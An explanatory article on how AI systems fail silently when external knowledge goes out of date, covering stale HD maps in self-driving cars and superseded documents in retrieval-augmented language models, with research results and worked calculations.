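# When an AI system's trusted background knowledge silently goes out of date

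## What does it mean for a system's background knowledge to be out of date?

Many AI systems depend on knowledge stored outside the model. A self-driving car carries a road map. A law firm's chatbot searches a collection of rulings and answers from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A coding assistant works from the documentation of the software it operates. Because this knowledge is kept separate, an operator can correct a map or replace a document without retraining the model. But roads close, courts overrule old decisions and programmers change their software. Until someone updates the record, the system keeps working from the old version, usually with no sign that anything is wrong.

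Knowledge of this kind is an *external prior*. It is stored outside the model, and the system treats it as true before looking at the case in hand. (In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to something before new evidence arrives.) Examples include a map entry showing a lane as open, a ruling in the law firm's collection, and a line of documentation stating that a program runs on port 8000 (a port is a numbered channel through which other programs reach it).

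### Stale, expired and superseded

An external prior is *stale* when it was once correct but is no longer true at the time of use. A map entry goes stale when a road crew closes the lane it shows, a legal ruling when a higher court overrules it, and a recorded port number when an engineer moves the program to port 8080. A map showing a lane that never existed is wrong but not stale, because it was never correct. A twenty-year-old map is fine if the street hasn't changed, and a map made this morning can be stale by noon, so age alone proves little about whether a prior is stale.

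Web engineers use the word "stale" in another sense. *HTTP Caching*, the RFC Editor's internet standard for stored copies of web pages, defines a copy as stale once its age exceeds a set lifetime. The publishing site normally chooses that lifetime by guessing how long the page will stay much the same, so a copy can be stale and still match the page exactly, or be wrong well before its lifetime ends.

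*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies AI agents that inherit short notes from earlier work, each with a link to the record behind it. A note counts as stale when the current record on the same question withdraws what the note states. Staleness therefore depends on both the note's content and the current record, and nobody can detect it by inspecting that content alone. The link to the original source stays correct, so a check that the note matches its source will pass.

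*Supersession* is the replacement of one fact, rule or document by a newer one on the same matter. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives an example from American law. In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades in which courts had deferred to federal agencies. Every copy of *Chevron* remained an authentic text of a real decision. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes an agent's memory store that holds both "the service runs on port 8000" and, after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". Similarly, a map survey that records a lane as closed supersedes an earlier one that showed it open.

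A system's knowledge can also go out of date before any newer record exists to replace it. For example, a bridge may wash out at night, hours before anyone records it, and until then a system cannot find the change by looking for a newer record.

The *validity interval* is the period during which a fact or recommendation holds. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes a fact's "valid time", when it is true in the world, from its "transaction time", when it is current in the database. Suppose a crew closes a lane on 3 March and the map's publisher enters the closure on 20 March. The map is stale for the seventeen days in between, although nothing in it has changed. A law textbook printed in January 2024 could state the *Chevron* doctrine correctly and still be out of date before the end of the year. For the port number, Yadav's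 store has explicit fields for the start of validity, the end of validity and the entry that replaced the old one.

Most documents lack such fields. They give the date of writing but no end date, because the people who write a rule seldom know when it will stop applying. Somebody has to add the end date later, to a document that may already exist in thousands of copies.

### Why no error appears

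A *silent failure* is a wrong result that a system produces without an error, a warning or a refusal. For example, the car plans its route through the closed lane. The chatbot cites the overruled decision in the correct format. The coding assistant connects to port 8000, where an old copy of the service is still running, and reads last year's data.

Software is good at catching defects such as a missing file, a broken link, or a letter where a number should be. A stale source has none of these defects. An outdated road map still loads, its lanes still join up, and it passes every check it passed on the day the publisher released it, because the file hasn't changed. The roads have changed, and detecting that requires looking outside the file, which is the work the stored copy was supposed to save.

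Outdated knowledge does not always go unnoticed, though. If nothing is running on port 8000 any more, the connection fails with an obvious error, and somebody fixes the documentation that afternoon. Outdated knowledge is dangerous when something still responds at the old address, because no error shows that the documentation is wrong.

Outdated data is even harder to notice when performance declines gradually. The section "Watch for silent failures" in Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, describes a data table that people had stopped updating. A learning system adjusts to such a table and continues to perform reasonably well, but gets a little worse each week. One table behind Google's Play app store was stale for six months without anyone seeing an outage. The loss became visible only when the table was refreshed, which raised the rate at which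 people installed apps by 2% with no other change.

AI search services are a more recent example. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) queried four companies' services every 45 minutes for about three days, asking for the current value of public counters that only rise, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. The number in each answer therefore showed how old the underlying copy was. Google's service was almost always current. OpenAI's answers typically lagged by about an hour, xAI's by about eight hours and Anthropic's by about eleven. Users could not see this lag because the answers did not include the copy's age. The web standard requires an ordinary cache to attach an age to any stored copy it serves without checking, but that information is lost somewhere between the cache and the finished answer.

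### Old sources, old weights and changed inputs

People also use "outdated" for the model itself. A language model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, reflect text up to a date called the *knowledge cutoff*. *ML Test Score*, a Google checklist for production systems, calls a model "stale" if its owners have not retrained it recently enough. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. Across six models, methods that look for signs of uncertainty or error did barely better than chance at identifying the facts that had changed, so this failure is silent too.

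A model's knowledge cutoff can be hard to determine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be up to a few months later than the stated one. Asking the model is unreliable because, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), it may give an overly cautious cutoff while also inventing events from long after its training ended. Some developers publish no cutoff date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists September 2024 for GPT-5 and October 2023 for GPT-4o, but nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2.

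Outdated weights and outdated sources need different repairs. An operator can replace a superseded ruling in a document collection right away, but new weights have to wait for the developer's next training run. The sources can also be out of date when the weights are not, and Ahmed and colleagues found that an outdated document can then overturn an answer the model would get right without it.

A system's inputs can also change so that they no longer resemble the ones it was built for, even though its map is right and its model may be recent. For example, snow might cover the lane markings. In Zinkevich's example, an upstream program changes, and a data field that used to be filled in for 90% of cases is suddenly filled in for 60%. A related problem in hospitals is calibration drift, in which predicted risks and actual outcomes diverge as patients, treatments or record-keeping change.

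An engineer can often tell whether the source or the model is out of date by replacing one at a time. If a current source corrects the answer while the model and input stay the same, the old source was stale. If the answer is still wrong, the engineer can try a newer model with the same source and input. Real cases are harder to diagnose. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) describes a company that bought a model to forecast demand for its goods and was delighted with it. A year later, the forecasts were leading the company to order too much of some items, which expired on the shelf, and too little of others. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the model was no longer usable. Customers had changed and the pattern in the model's weights had become outdated, two problems that are hard for a company to tell apart. The easiest repair, replacing an outdated source, was not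 available because the company had no map or document to replace.

### What a stale map does to a judgement

Whether good sensors protect a system from a bad map depends on how much weight the system gives the map. A small calculation shows how much difference that weight can make.

Suppose the map gives a 99% probability that a lane is open. A sensor then returns a reading that is 20 times more likely if the lane is closed than if it is open. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the lane is closed by 20.

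Odds of closure before the reading: 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

Odds of closure after the reading: 0.0101 × 20 ≈ 0.202

Probability of closure: 0.202 / 1.202 ≈ 17%

A car that brakes only if the road is more likely closed than open will keep driving. The sensor worked and the arithmetic is correct. The problem is the 99% figure. It may fairly describe how accurately the surveyors worked, but it leaves out the chance that the road has changed since they left.

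Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the entry is stale and, for simplicity, that the lane is closed exactly when the entry is stale. The odds of closure before the reading are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The reading multiplies these odds by 20, to about 2.2, which is a probability of about 69%, so the car now stops on the same reading.

The result does not depend on the simplification. If current entries keep the 1% survey error, the probability of closure is 71%. If a stale entry only makes the lane equally likely to be open or closed, it is still 56%. More evidence also helps. After a second, independent reading of the same strength, even the system that ignores staleness reaches 80%, but a car at speed may not have time for another reading. The higher the probability the map gives to the lane being open, the more readings the system needs. At 99.99%, closure does not become the likelier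 option until the fourth such reading. At 100%, no amount of evidence can change the system's conclusion.

### How fast a store goes out of date

The 10% has to come from somewhere. A useful starting point is a formula from the early days of web search, when engineers had to decide how often to revisit the pages they had copied. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, define freshness as the share of stored entries that match their real-world counterparts. Let each entry change at random moments at an average rate λ, and let the operator refresh it at a fixed interval T. The probability that an entry is still current at time t after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

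freshness = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Take facts that last two years on average, so that λ is 0.5 a year.

| Refresh interval | Stale on average | Stale just before a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 4% |
| Three months | 6% | 12% |
| One year | 21% | 39% |
| Two years | 37% | 63% |

Let λ be the rate at which facts go out of date and T the time between refreshes. When T is short, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so refreshing twice as often about halves it. Irregular refreshes raise the stale share. If λ is 0.5 per year, refreshing once a year on average but at random times leaves 33% of the knowledge stale, compared with 21% when refreshes are exactly a year apart.

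The formula assumes that changes are random and independent (a "Poisson process"), and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still describes this as the most standard assumption in the field. Some evidence supports it. Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. They could not test pages that changed many times a day, because they visited only daily, or pages that hardly ever changed, because four months was too short. They also conceded that pages updated on a regular schedule might not fit.

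Estimates of how often stored knowledge is stale do fail when changes follow a schedule. Suppose a rule changes exactly every two years and the system checks it once a year. If the check falls just after the change, the copy is almost never stale, but if it falls just before, the copy is stale nearly half the time. Clustered changes cause a different problem. One court decision can make hundreds of documents stale at once, and one software release can rename fifty functions. The long-run average is still correct, but it combines long quiet periods with a few weeks when many items are stale, so "2% stale" is a poor guide to the day after the ruling.

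Averages also don't show which entries are stale. If half the entries never change and half change once a year, a yearly refresh leaves 18% stale overall, but all of those are in the volatile half, where the figure is 37%. Maximising average freshness can make the volatile entries even staler. With five entries that change one to five times a day and a budget of five refreshes a day, Cho and Garcia-Molina's best schedule never refreshes the fastest-changing entry. That is sensible for a search engine counting pages, but it would be a terrible policy for a road map whose fastest-changing entries are lane closures.

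Finally, λ is harder to measure for facts than for files. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, fitted the same kind of curve to web pages retrieved for different sorts of question. Half of the pages behind fast-moving questions, such as live prices, had changed within about three hours. For "timeless" questions about history and definitions, the half-life was 22 days, which is far too short for historical facts, because pages change their banners and view counters as well as their content. A language model judged 396 of the detected changes and found that only 34.3% affected the answer. The judge was a small model, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that an operator who estimates λ by comparing files will overstate how fast the facts change, perhaps by a factor of three.

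## What happens when a vehicle's map no longer matches the road?

An automated vehicle can carry two kinds of road map. A navigation map, like the one in a phone, stores roads as lines and records how they connect. An HD (high-definition) map records individual lanes, with positions accurate to a few centimetres. It includes lane boundaries and how they are painted, kerbs and crosswalks, and often stop signs, traffic lights and speed limits. Many HD maps also have a point cloud, a three-dimensional model of the street built from laser measurements. *SceneEdited* (2025), a data set for research on updating HD maps, treats the point cloud and the drawn lanes as separate layers. One layer can go out of date without the other, because repainting a junction changes the lanes but hardly alters the shape of the street.

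Driving software uses the map at four points, one of which is localisation, or working out where the car is. Satellite positioning is accurate only to within metres, so the software matches sensor data to mapped features to locate the car to within centimetres. A mapped lane line that no longer exists on the road produces a bad match. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *RTMap*, using drives that included real road changes. When their model set aside outdated map elements before matching, its average sideways error fell from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

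Lane perception software works out the lanes around the car from its cameras and laser scanners. The map fills in what a lorry is hiding or what lies too far ahead to detect. Prediction software then uses the lanes to guess where other vehicles will go, assuming that drivers mostly follow them. *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 10% loss of performance when one common prediction method has no informative map. Finally, the planner chooses the car's own path. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes the map at this stage as a set of legal "rails" along which a vehicle may travel.

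One wrong lane on the map can therefore affect all four stages. If the predictor forecasts that a neighbouring car will use that lane and the planner also routes the vehicle along it, their agreement is not evidence that the lane exists, because both use the same map.

### How often the road changes

Lambert and Hays, working at the self-driving company Argo AI, used its fleet's records to estimate how quickly an HD map goes out of date. They divided city maps into squares 30 metres on a side and counted those where the lane layout or a crosswalk changed within five months. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 changed in Palo Alto. The figures exclude motorways and any square the fleet had visited fewer than five times.

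At Pittsburgh's rate, about 1.6% of squares would be out of date after a year without updates. A mile of road passes through some 54 squares, so a car with a year-old map would meet nearly one changed square per mile on average. One repainting job can alter a whole street, so the changes would be clustered, and the car would go long stretches without trouble and then meet several wrong squares in a row.

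### Detecting a change from the car

*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two types of change detection. A single vehicle can compare the map with the road during one drive, or an operator can combine data from several drives. *Trust, but Verify* covers single-drive detection and was the first work to test it on a public dataset of real changes.

The method assumes the car's position is known accurately. The software draws the part of the HD map around the car from the front camera's viewpoint, using laser measurements to leave out anything hidden behind an obstacle. It then stacks this drawing on top of the camera image, so that a mapped crosswalk lies over the patch of road where the crosswalk should be. A third layer labels which pixels look like road, lane marking or crosswalk. A neural network takes all three layers as input and classifies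 the map as either matching the road or not.

To build the data set, Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving from more than nine months of fleet operations. Three separate panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described each change. The finished set has 1,043 recordings from six North American cities, averaging 54 seconds each. Just over 200 contain a real change, such as a removed crosswalk or a three-lane road repainted with two lanes.

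That was too few for both training and testing, so the researchers kept all the real changes for testing. For training, they took recordings where the map was correct and altered the map, because deleting a line from a map file is much easier than faking a convincing photograph of a repainted street. They used six kinds of alteration, including removing a crosswalk, adding a bike lane and turning a double yellow line into a single one, with rules to keep the altered maps plausible.

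In tests on real changes visible from the front camera, the best model's accuracy averaged about 73% (72% on changed scenes and 74% on unchanged ones), where guessing would score 50%. It scored 84% on artificial changes. Lambert and Hays concluded that it was not accurate enough for use in a vehicle.

The researchers put the chance of being at a changed square at any given moment at about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a detector that catches 72% of changed scenes but also flags 26% of unchanged ones would raise roughly 6,500 false alarms for every correct one. Pooling reports from many cars would remove only some of these, because a shadow or worn marking that causes a false alarm in one car may do the same in the next.

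Progress since then has been modest on tests that use real changes. In 2025, Du and colleagues used the same data to test a model that detects changes while also locating the car and drawing the lanes. They tested only added and removed crosswalks, and their model scored 57.4%, against 54.1% for the original method. Both scores are close to guessing, though they aren't comparable with the earlier 73%, which came from a different selection of changes. The new model caught 48.9% of the changed scenes, up from 40%.

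### Giving models a damaged map

In much of the later research, a model combines the old map with current sensor data to draw a corrected map of the surroundings, rather than to detect whether the old map is wrong. Researchers score the drawing with *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100. The score rises when the model draws lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks in roughly the right place, usually within 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and falls when the model misses lines or invents them.

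Sun and colleagues built a model of this kind, MapEX, and simulated outdated maps by damaging correct ones. In scenario 3a, they deleted half of the crosswalks and lane dividers, added some false crosswalks and slightly warped the whole map. In scenario 3b, the model received the damaged map half of the time and the correct one otherwise, without being told which. The underlying model scored about 61 using sensors alone. MapEX scored 85.9 with the damaged maps and 93.1 with the mixture.

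Another of their results weakens this seemingly strong evidence that an old map is much better than none. A version given only the damaged map, with no sensor data, scored 73.3 in scenario 3a, well above the 61 from sensors alone. The "outdated" map still contained most of the right answer, particularly the road edges, which the researchers had warped only a little, so a model could do well by copying it. For crosswalks, which the damage affected most, the gain was smaller, from about 60 to 74.

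Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024), in *M3TR*, changed both how the map was damaged and how the model was scored to deal with this. They argued that real changes don't scatter at random over a map. When a road crew adds a bike lane, for example, every line belonging to that road becomes invalid while the next street stays as it was. So they removed whole units, such as the lane the car is in or the road it is on, and scored the model only on the lines it had not been given. On one large data set, their model scored 56.5 when only the car's own lane was missing from the map and 47.9 with no map at all. The two scores cover different sets of lines, but the surrounding map does seem to help a model reconstruct the missing part. However, the experiment makes the large assumption that something else has already worked out which parts of the map are invalid and removed them, the task on which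 the detectors above did poorly.

A model can also come to depend on its map. In *Uni-PrevPredMap*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model that always had a map available. It scored 82.9 with a map and only 16.6 without one. They trained another version under three conditions: no prior information, the model's own recent drawings of the road, and those drawings plus a deliberately displaced map. This version scored 80.9 with a displaced map and 74.0 without any map, two points lower than the first version with a map but far higher without one. They then tested it on other kinds of map damage.

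| Map given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct map | 85.6 |
| Up to 10 false elements added | 85.2 |
| Up to 10 elements deleted | 82.5 |
| Each altered element moved by up to 6 metres | 80.9 |
| Whole map shifted by up to 9 metres | 74.6 |
| No map | 74.0 |

With every kind of map damage, the model still scored at least as well as it did with no map. Adding false elements did the least harm, which suggests that the model is good at rejecting lines it doesn't detect on the road. Shifting the whole map did much more harm, probably because the elements of a shifted map remain consistent with each other, so the error can be found only by comparing the map with the road.

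In *NavMapFusion*, Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model plain road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The lines raised its score from 22.4 to 26.6 on a patch of road 100 metres long. These scores are lower than the previous ones mainly because the patch is longer and the test streets do not appear in the training data. The researchers then deleted lines at random to imitate an outdated map. Once more than about 70% of the lines were missing, the model did worse than with no map. It had apparently learned that there is probably no road where the map shows none, and it kept applying that rule after the lines were deleted.

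A map of the wrong place did more harm, especially when it was believable. The model's score fell to 17.8 when it received the map for another real location in the data set, but only to 20.1 when the map was centred on a random point, often nowhere near a road.

Training on faulty maps reduced both problems. When Monninger and colleagues removed 10% of the map lines during training, the model's performance fell more gradually as lines went missing, and it was only slightly worse with a complete map. When they supplied the wrong location's map in 10% of training cases, the score with a wrong map rose from 17.8 to 24.0, but the score with the right map fell from 26.6 to 24.7. How much of that loss is worth accepting depends on how often the map will be wrong, which the lane calculation in the previous section also required.

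### Why artificial changes mislead

All of these experiments imitate staleness by editing a correct map, and there is good evidence that a model can pass such a test for the wrong reasons. The clearest evidence is a control experiment in *Trust, but Verify*, in which Lambert and Hays trained a version of their detector that saw only the map and never the road. A map alone does not show whether it is out of date, so this version should have been useless. It scored 84% on artificial changes, as high as the best full model, but 54% on real ones.

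The map-only detector had learned to recognise tampering. The researchers found that oddities in the map, such as lopsided crosswalk layouts and unusual paint patterns, influenced its answers. A map that was correct last year lacks the oddities that made artificial changes easy to spot, because surveyors drew it from a real street.

Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) also tested the map-correcting models in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*. They worked at Nuro, a self-driving company that had kept its old maps. They compared its 2020 and 2023 maps to find places that had changed substantially, then collected 30-second drives through those places from late 2023. They gave the model the 2020 map and the 2023 sensor data, and scored the map it drew against the 2023 map. For training, they altered maps artificially in many ways: they dropped,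 duplicated and mislabelled features, moved single points or whole features, rotated the map, and warped it smoothly so that neighbouring lines moved together. A substantial gap between artificial and real changes remained, and they judged that it limits the usefulness of current models of this kind.

More realistic training maps seem to help. For *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) edited maps by hand instead of by script, making changes a road authority might make, such as widening a road or reserving a lane for buses, and recorded each edit line by line. They also drew the correct new maps that were missing from Lambert and Hays's original release of real changes. Models trained on the hand-edited maps showed a much smaller gap when tested on those real changes. The test set is public, though it has only 111 scenes. Peng and colleagues still relied on artificial damage for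 every score in the version of their work published in October 2026. Their one test of a thoroughly outdated map used a mirror image of the correct one, and they presented the result only as an illustration, without measuring it. They left a full test on naturally ageing maps to future work.

### Construction zones and the Waymo recall

The research above is mostly about permanent changes. Temporary ones, such as a lane closed for roadworks, are far more common in cities, but Lambert and Hays deliberately left them out. They proposed that a car should recognise cones and barriers as objects, as it does pedestrians and parked cars, instead of checking its map for them. This division is practical because a crew can close a lane in minutes, and no map publisher can promise to record the closure before the next car arrives.

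Construction zones have since become a serious problem for robotaxis. In June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Stale background knowledge is one possible cause, since a car's software may trust an outdated map too much. But the car's sensors may instead fail to recognise the cones, or the car may recognise them and still give priority to something else, such as keeping its lane in fast traffic.

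The outcome looks the same in all three cases, so an investigator can't identify the cause from the number of recalled vehicles or from the fact that they could enter the zones. The investigator could apply the replacement test from the previous section by replaying the approach with the closure added to the map. If the car still drove in, a fresher map would not have helped. If it stayed out, the map contributed, although the sensors may also have been at fault.

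### Should a self-driving car need an HD map?

Engineers disagree about whether HD maps are worth their upkeep. Lambert and Hays noted in 2021 that some researchers doubted these maps could support self-driving in the long run and had turned to systems without them.

The most common objection to HD maps is their cost. Specialised vehicles have to survey the streets and people have to label the results, and the work has to be repeated as the streets change. Nuro's engineers have used HD maps for driverless operations in several cities. In *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that limitations which were once rare become more frequent as a deployment grows, and they give HD map maintenance as a perfect example. Another objection concerns safety. Since no map is always current, a car must be able to drive correctly when its map is wrong, and critics can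 ask why a car that does this reliably needs the map.

Defenders of HD maps answer that sensors cannot detect the road far enough ahead. In the experiments by Monninger and colleagues, the model without a map scored 35.6 on a patch of road 60 metres long and 6.1 on one 150 metres long, even though the scoring for the longer patch was more lenient. Adding road lines from a navigation map made no difference at the short distance but improved the score by more than half at the long one, which is the distance a car needs at speed. Maps also show what is hidden around a corner and record facts that a camera may be unable to read from the road surface, such as which lane leads to which exit. Immel and colleagues point out that the maps models draw while driving still lack much of the information in a full HD map. Bateman and colleagues, although they criticize the upkeep of HD maps, found in 2024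 that drawing maps well enough for safe driverless operation remained a significant challenge outside motorways and simple roads.

In practice, the two camps differ less than their argument suggests. Sun and colleagues observe that even "map-free" systems tend to use an ordinary navigation map, so they too can receive outdated information, though less of it. Some supporters of detailed maps, meanwhile, want to replace the survey vehicles with customers' own cars. Du and colleagues combined the lane drawings from repeated drives along the same roads. On straight stretches, the combined map scored 45.6 after the second drive and 57.6 after the third, while methods that mostly draw from a single drive scored between 37 and 40. These numbers are rough because they had only 15 suitable recordings. A map of this kind would be updated wherever cars go often, but updates would still be slow to reach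 quiet streets.

The scores for driving without a map also need a correction. On nuScenes, the most widely used data set, many of the test streets also appear in the training data. When Immel and colleagues separated the two geographically and used more detailed labels, a standard model's score from sensors alone fell from about 61 to 22.9. Some of that drop comes from the harder labels. The rest suggests that the model had partly memorised the streets and was using a map stored in its weights, which would also go out of date if the streets were repainted.

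## What does a language model do with a superseded document?

When someone asks a RAG system a question, a search engine first finds documents that look relevant. The software cuts these into short passages, since most of a long document usually has nothing to do with the question. An embedding model then turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and the software ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's, a rough measure of similarity in meaning. The software pastes the best few passages into a prompt along with the question, and a language model, called the reader, writes the answer. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a typical configuration, with 20 documents, passages of up to 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), and five passages for the reader.

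None of these steps checks whether a passage is still true. In the *HoH* tests, at least one outdated passage reached the top five for 55% of questions, even though the search engine favoured recent pages. Once the search returns an outdated passage, the language model is the last part of the system that could disregard it.

### Old and new text side by side

Ouyang and colleagues built a set of questions, each with a known old answer and a known new one, by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software listed the sentences that had changed, and a small language model filtered out those that had only been reworded. A larger model then wrote questions that the old and new sentences answer differently. For example, the June snapshot gives Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, and the July snapshot gives Lord Ashton of Hyde.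 This produced 96,124 questions. Some are rather strange, such as one that asks which opponent Jamaica's football team had played when Wikipedia's editors last updated the players' statistics.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on 10,000 of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000. They gave one point for a correct answer and none for "unsure", subtracted one for a wrong answer, and expressed the total as a percentage. The models all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

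In the comparison below, the reader model always receives three passages, one of which contains the current answer. The only difference is whether one of the other two is outdated or merely unhelpful.

| Reader | Current passage plus two unhelpful ones | Current passage plus one outdated and one unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
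| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |

Replacing one unhelpful passage with an outdated one lowered scores by 22 to 39 points. Raising the number of unhelpful passages from two to six lowered the larger Llama's score by less than one point, so clutter alone did not cause the drop. The models also had the information they needed to choose correctly, because the prompt included today's date, the date each page was last changed, and an instruction to give an up-to-date answer.

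Ouyang and colleagues summarise the damage as a drop of at least 20%, but the size depends heavily on the order of the passages. In the table, the most relevant passage comes first. Given only the newer and the outdated passage, the larger Llama scored 83.9 with the newer one first and 61.0 with it last. The better of those scores was only about five points below its score with no outdated text. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, scoring 7.8 with the newer passage first and 61.5 with it last. With five unhelpful passages added, Qwen's newest-first score fell to −2.8, which is worse than if it had declined every question. Sorting passages by date could therefore help one model and severely hurt another, and an operator would have to repeat the test after every change of model.

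Results were worst when the search missed the current passage and found only the outdated one. With no documents, Qwen declined to answer 97% of the questions and got 2% wrong. Given an outdated passage and an unhelpful one, it got 71% wrong. For the larger Llama, wrong answers rose from 29% to 83%. It is hard to call this a defect in the model, since the outdated page was often only a month old and a careful person would have relied on it too. But the user is worse off, because they get a definite but wrong answer backed by a recent source instead of being told that the model is unsure.

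### Losing an answer that was right

Most of the *HoH* questions concern changes that happened after the models' training, so the models knew few of the correct answers to begin with. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether an outdated document can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. They collected 317 reversals, which are questions whose officially correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, standard medical advice was once to routinely prescribe beta blockers after a heart attack that leaves the heart pumping normally, but medical authorities have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. The researchers verified each question's old and new answers against dated official sources.

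Each model first answers without any document. Let E be the set of questions it gets right. The model then answers the same questions with an outdated document in the prompt, and

poisoning rate = (questions in E that it now gets wrong) / (all questions in E)

The rate excludes questions the model got wrong from the start, so it measures only the harm done by the document. A vague reply counts as wrong.

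In the mildest version of the test, the prompt contained one line giving a year and the old recommendation, with no instruction about how to use it. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30%. Adding an instruction to prefer the document, which read in part "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation", raised these rates to 75% and 66%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

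The higher pair of figures partly measures how well models follow instructions, since a model told to favour the document is doing what the prompt asked when it gives the old answer. The 30% and 37% are better evidence of misjudgement. Still, the instructed version is closer to how many people build these systems. Operators tell a model to stick to the documents to stop it from inventing things, but this also makes the system more exposed to old documents. The *HoH* prompt also asked for an answer "based on the documents".

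With the instruction in place, the share of correct answers lost varied a great deal by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not reliably safer, and they did worse than the small ones in medicine. Without the instruction, the two small models lost 15% to 44% of their correct answers outside medicine.

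These are old models, but Ahmed and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. On its own, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. The share was much smaller in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are too small to show much. So, at least in medicine, knowing the right answer does not by itself protect a model from outdated documents.

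### When is retrieval worth the risk?

Turning retrieval off would avoid the problem, but models would then be less accurate about recent changes. From its weights alone, GPT-4o correctly answered all 33 questions about medical reversals settled years ago, but only 76% of the 87 questions about recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder. Current documents largely close this gap. When given the up-to-date document for each medical question, each of six open models answered at least 86 of the 87 correctly.

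The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many outdated documents a system can tolerate. Qwen 2.5 7B got 51 of the 87 medical questions right unaided and 86 right with current documents. With outdated ones and the instruction to follow them, it kept 12 of the 51. Suppose that a share p of the documents it receives are outdated, and that an outdated document never corrects an answer that was wrong. Retrieval then helps as long as

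86(1 − p) + 12p > 51

which holds while p is below about 47%. GPT-5.5 got 83 right unaided and kept only 9 of them. Even if current documents brought it to a perfect 87, retrieval would help only while p stayed below about 5%. A model that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from the documents and nearly as much to lose.

This applies only to questions whose answers have changed, like those in the test. Retrieval also supplies facts that no model has in its weights, such as a company's own records, and the gain from those is much larger. But p is likely to be high for questions whose answers have changed, whatever its average for the whole collection.

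### The same document on two dates

The poisoning test shows that the model follows documents, but not whether it takes account of time. The outdated and current documents recommend different things, so a model that copies any document it receives would fail with the outdated one and succeed with the current one.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the document stays the same. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. The model sees the old evidence twice, once with a date when it was still valid and once with a later date when it no longer was. The question, the evidence and the two answer options are character for character the same. A model that handles time correctly should choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new one for the later date.

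The score was the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A perfect model would score 100%, and a model that ignored the date would score 0%. The researchers tested three versions: one with only dates, one with a sentence stating when the evidence stops applying, and one with the same information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
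|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 94% | 100% |

Dates alone changed very little. When the prompt gave an end date, the two large models switched almost every time. The small models improved but still failed on most questions.

The low scores in the first column overstate the models' failure, because a publication date of 2015 and a current date of 2026 do not reveal that a committee withdrew the advice in 2023. To switch answers, the model must have learned about the withdrawal in training and connect it with the text in the prompt. When the prompt includes an end date, the model only has to decide which of two dates is later, so the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The experiment shows that large models will apply a validity interval if given one, but most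 documents come without an end date.

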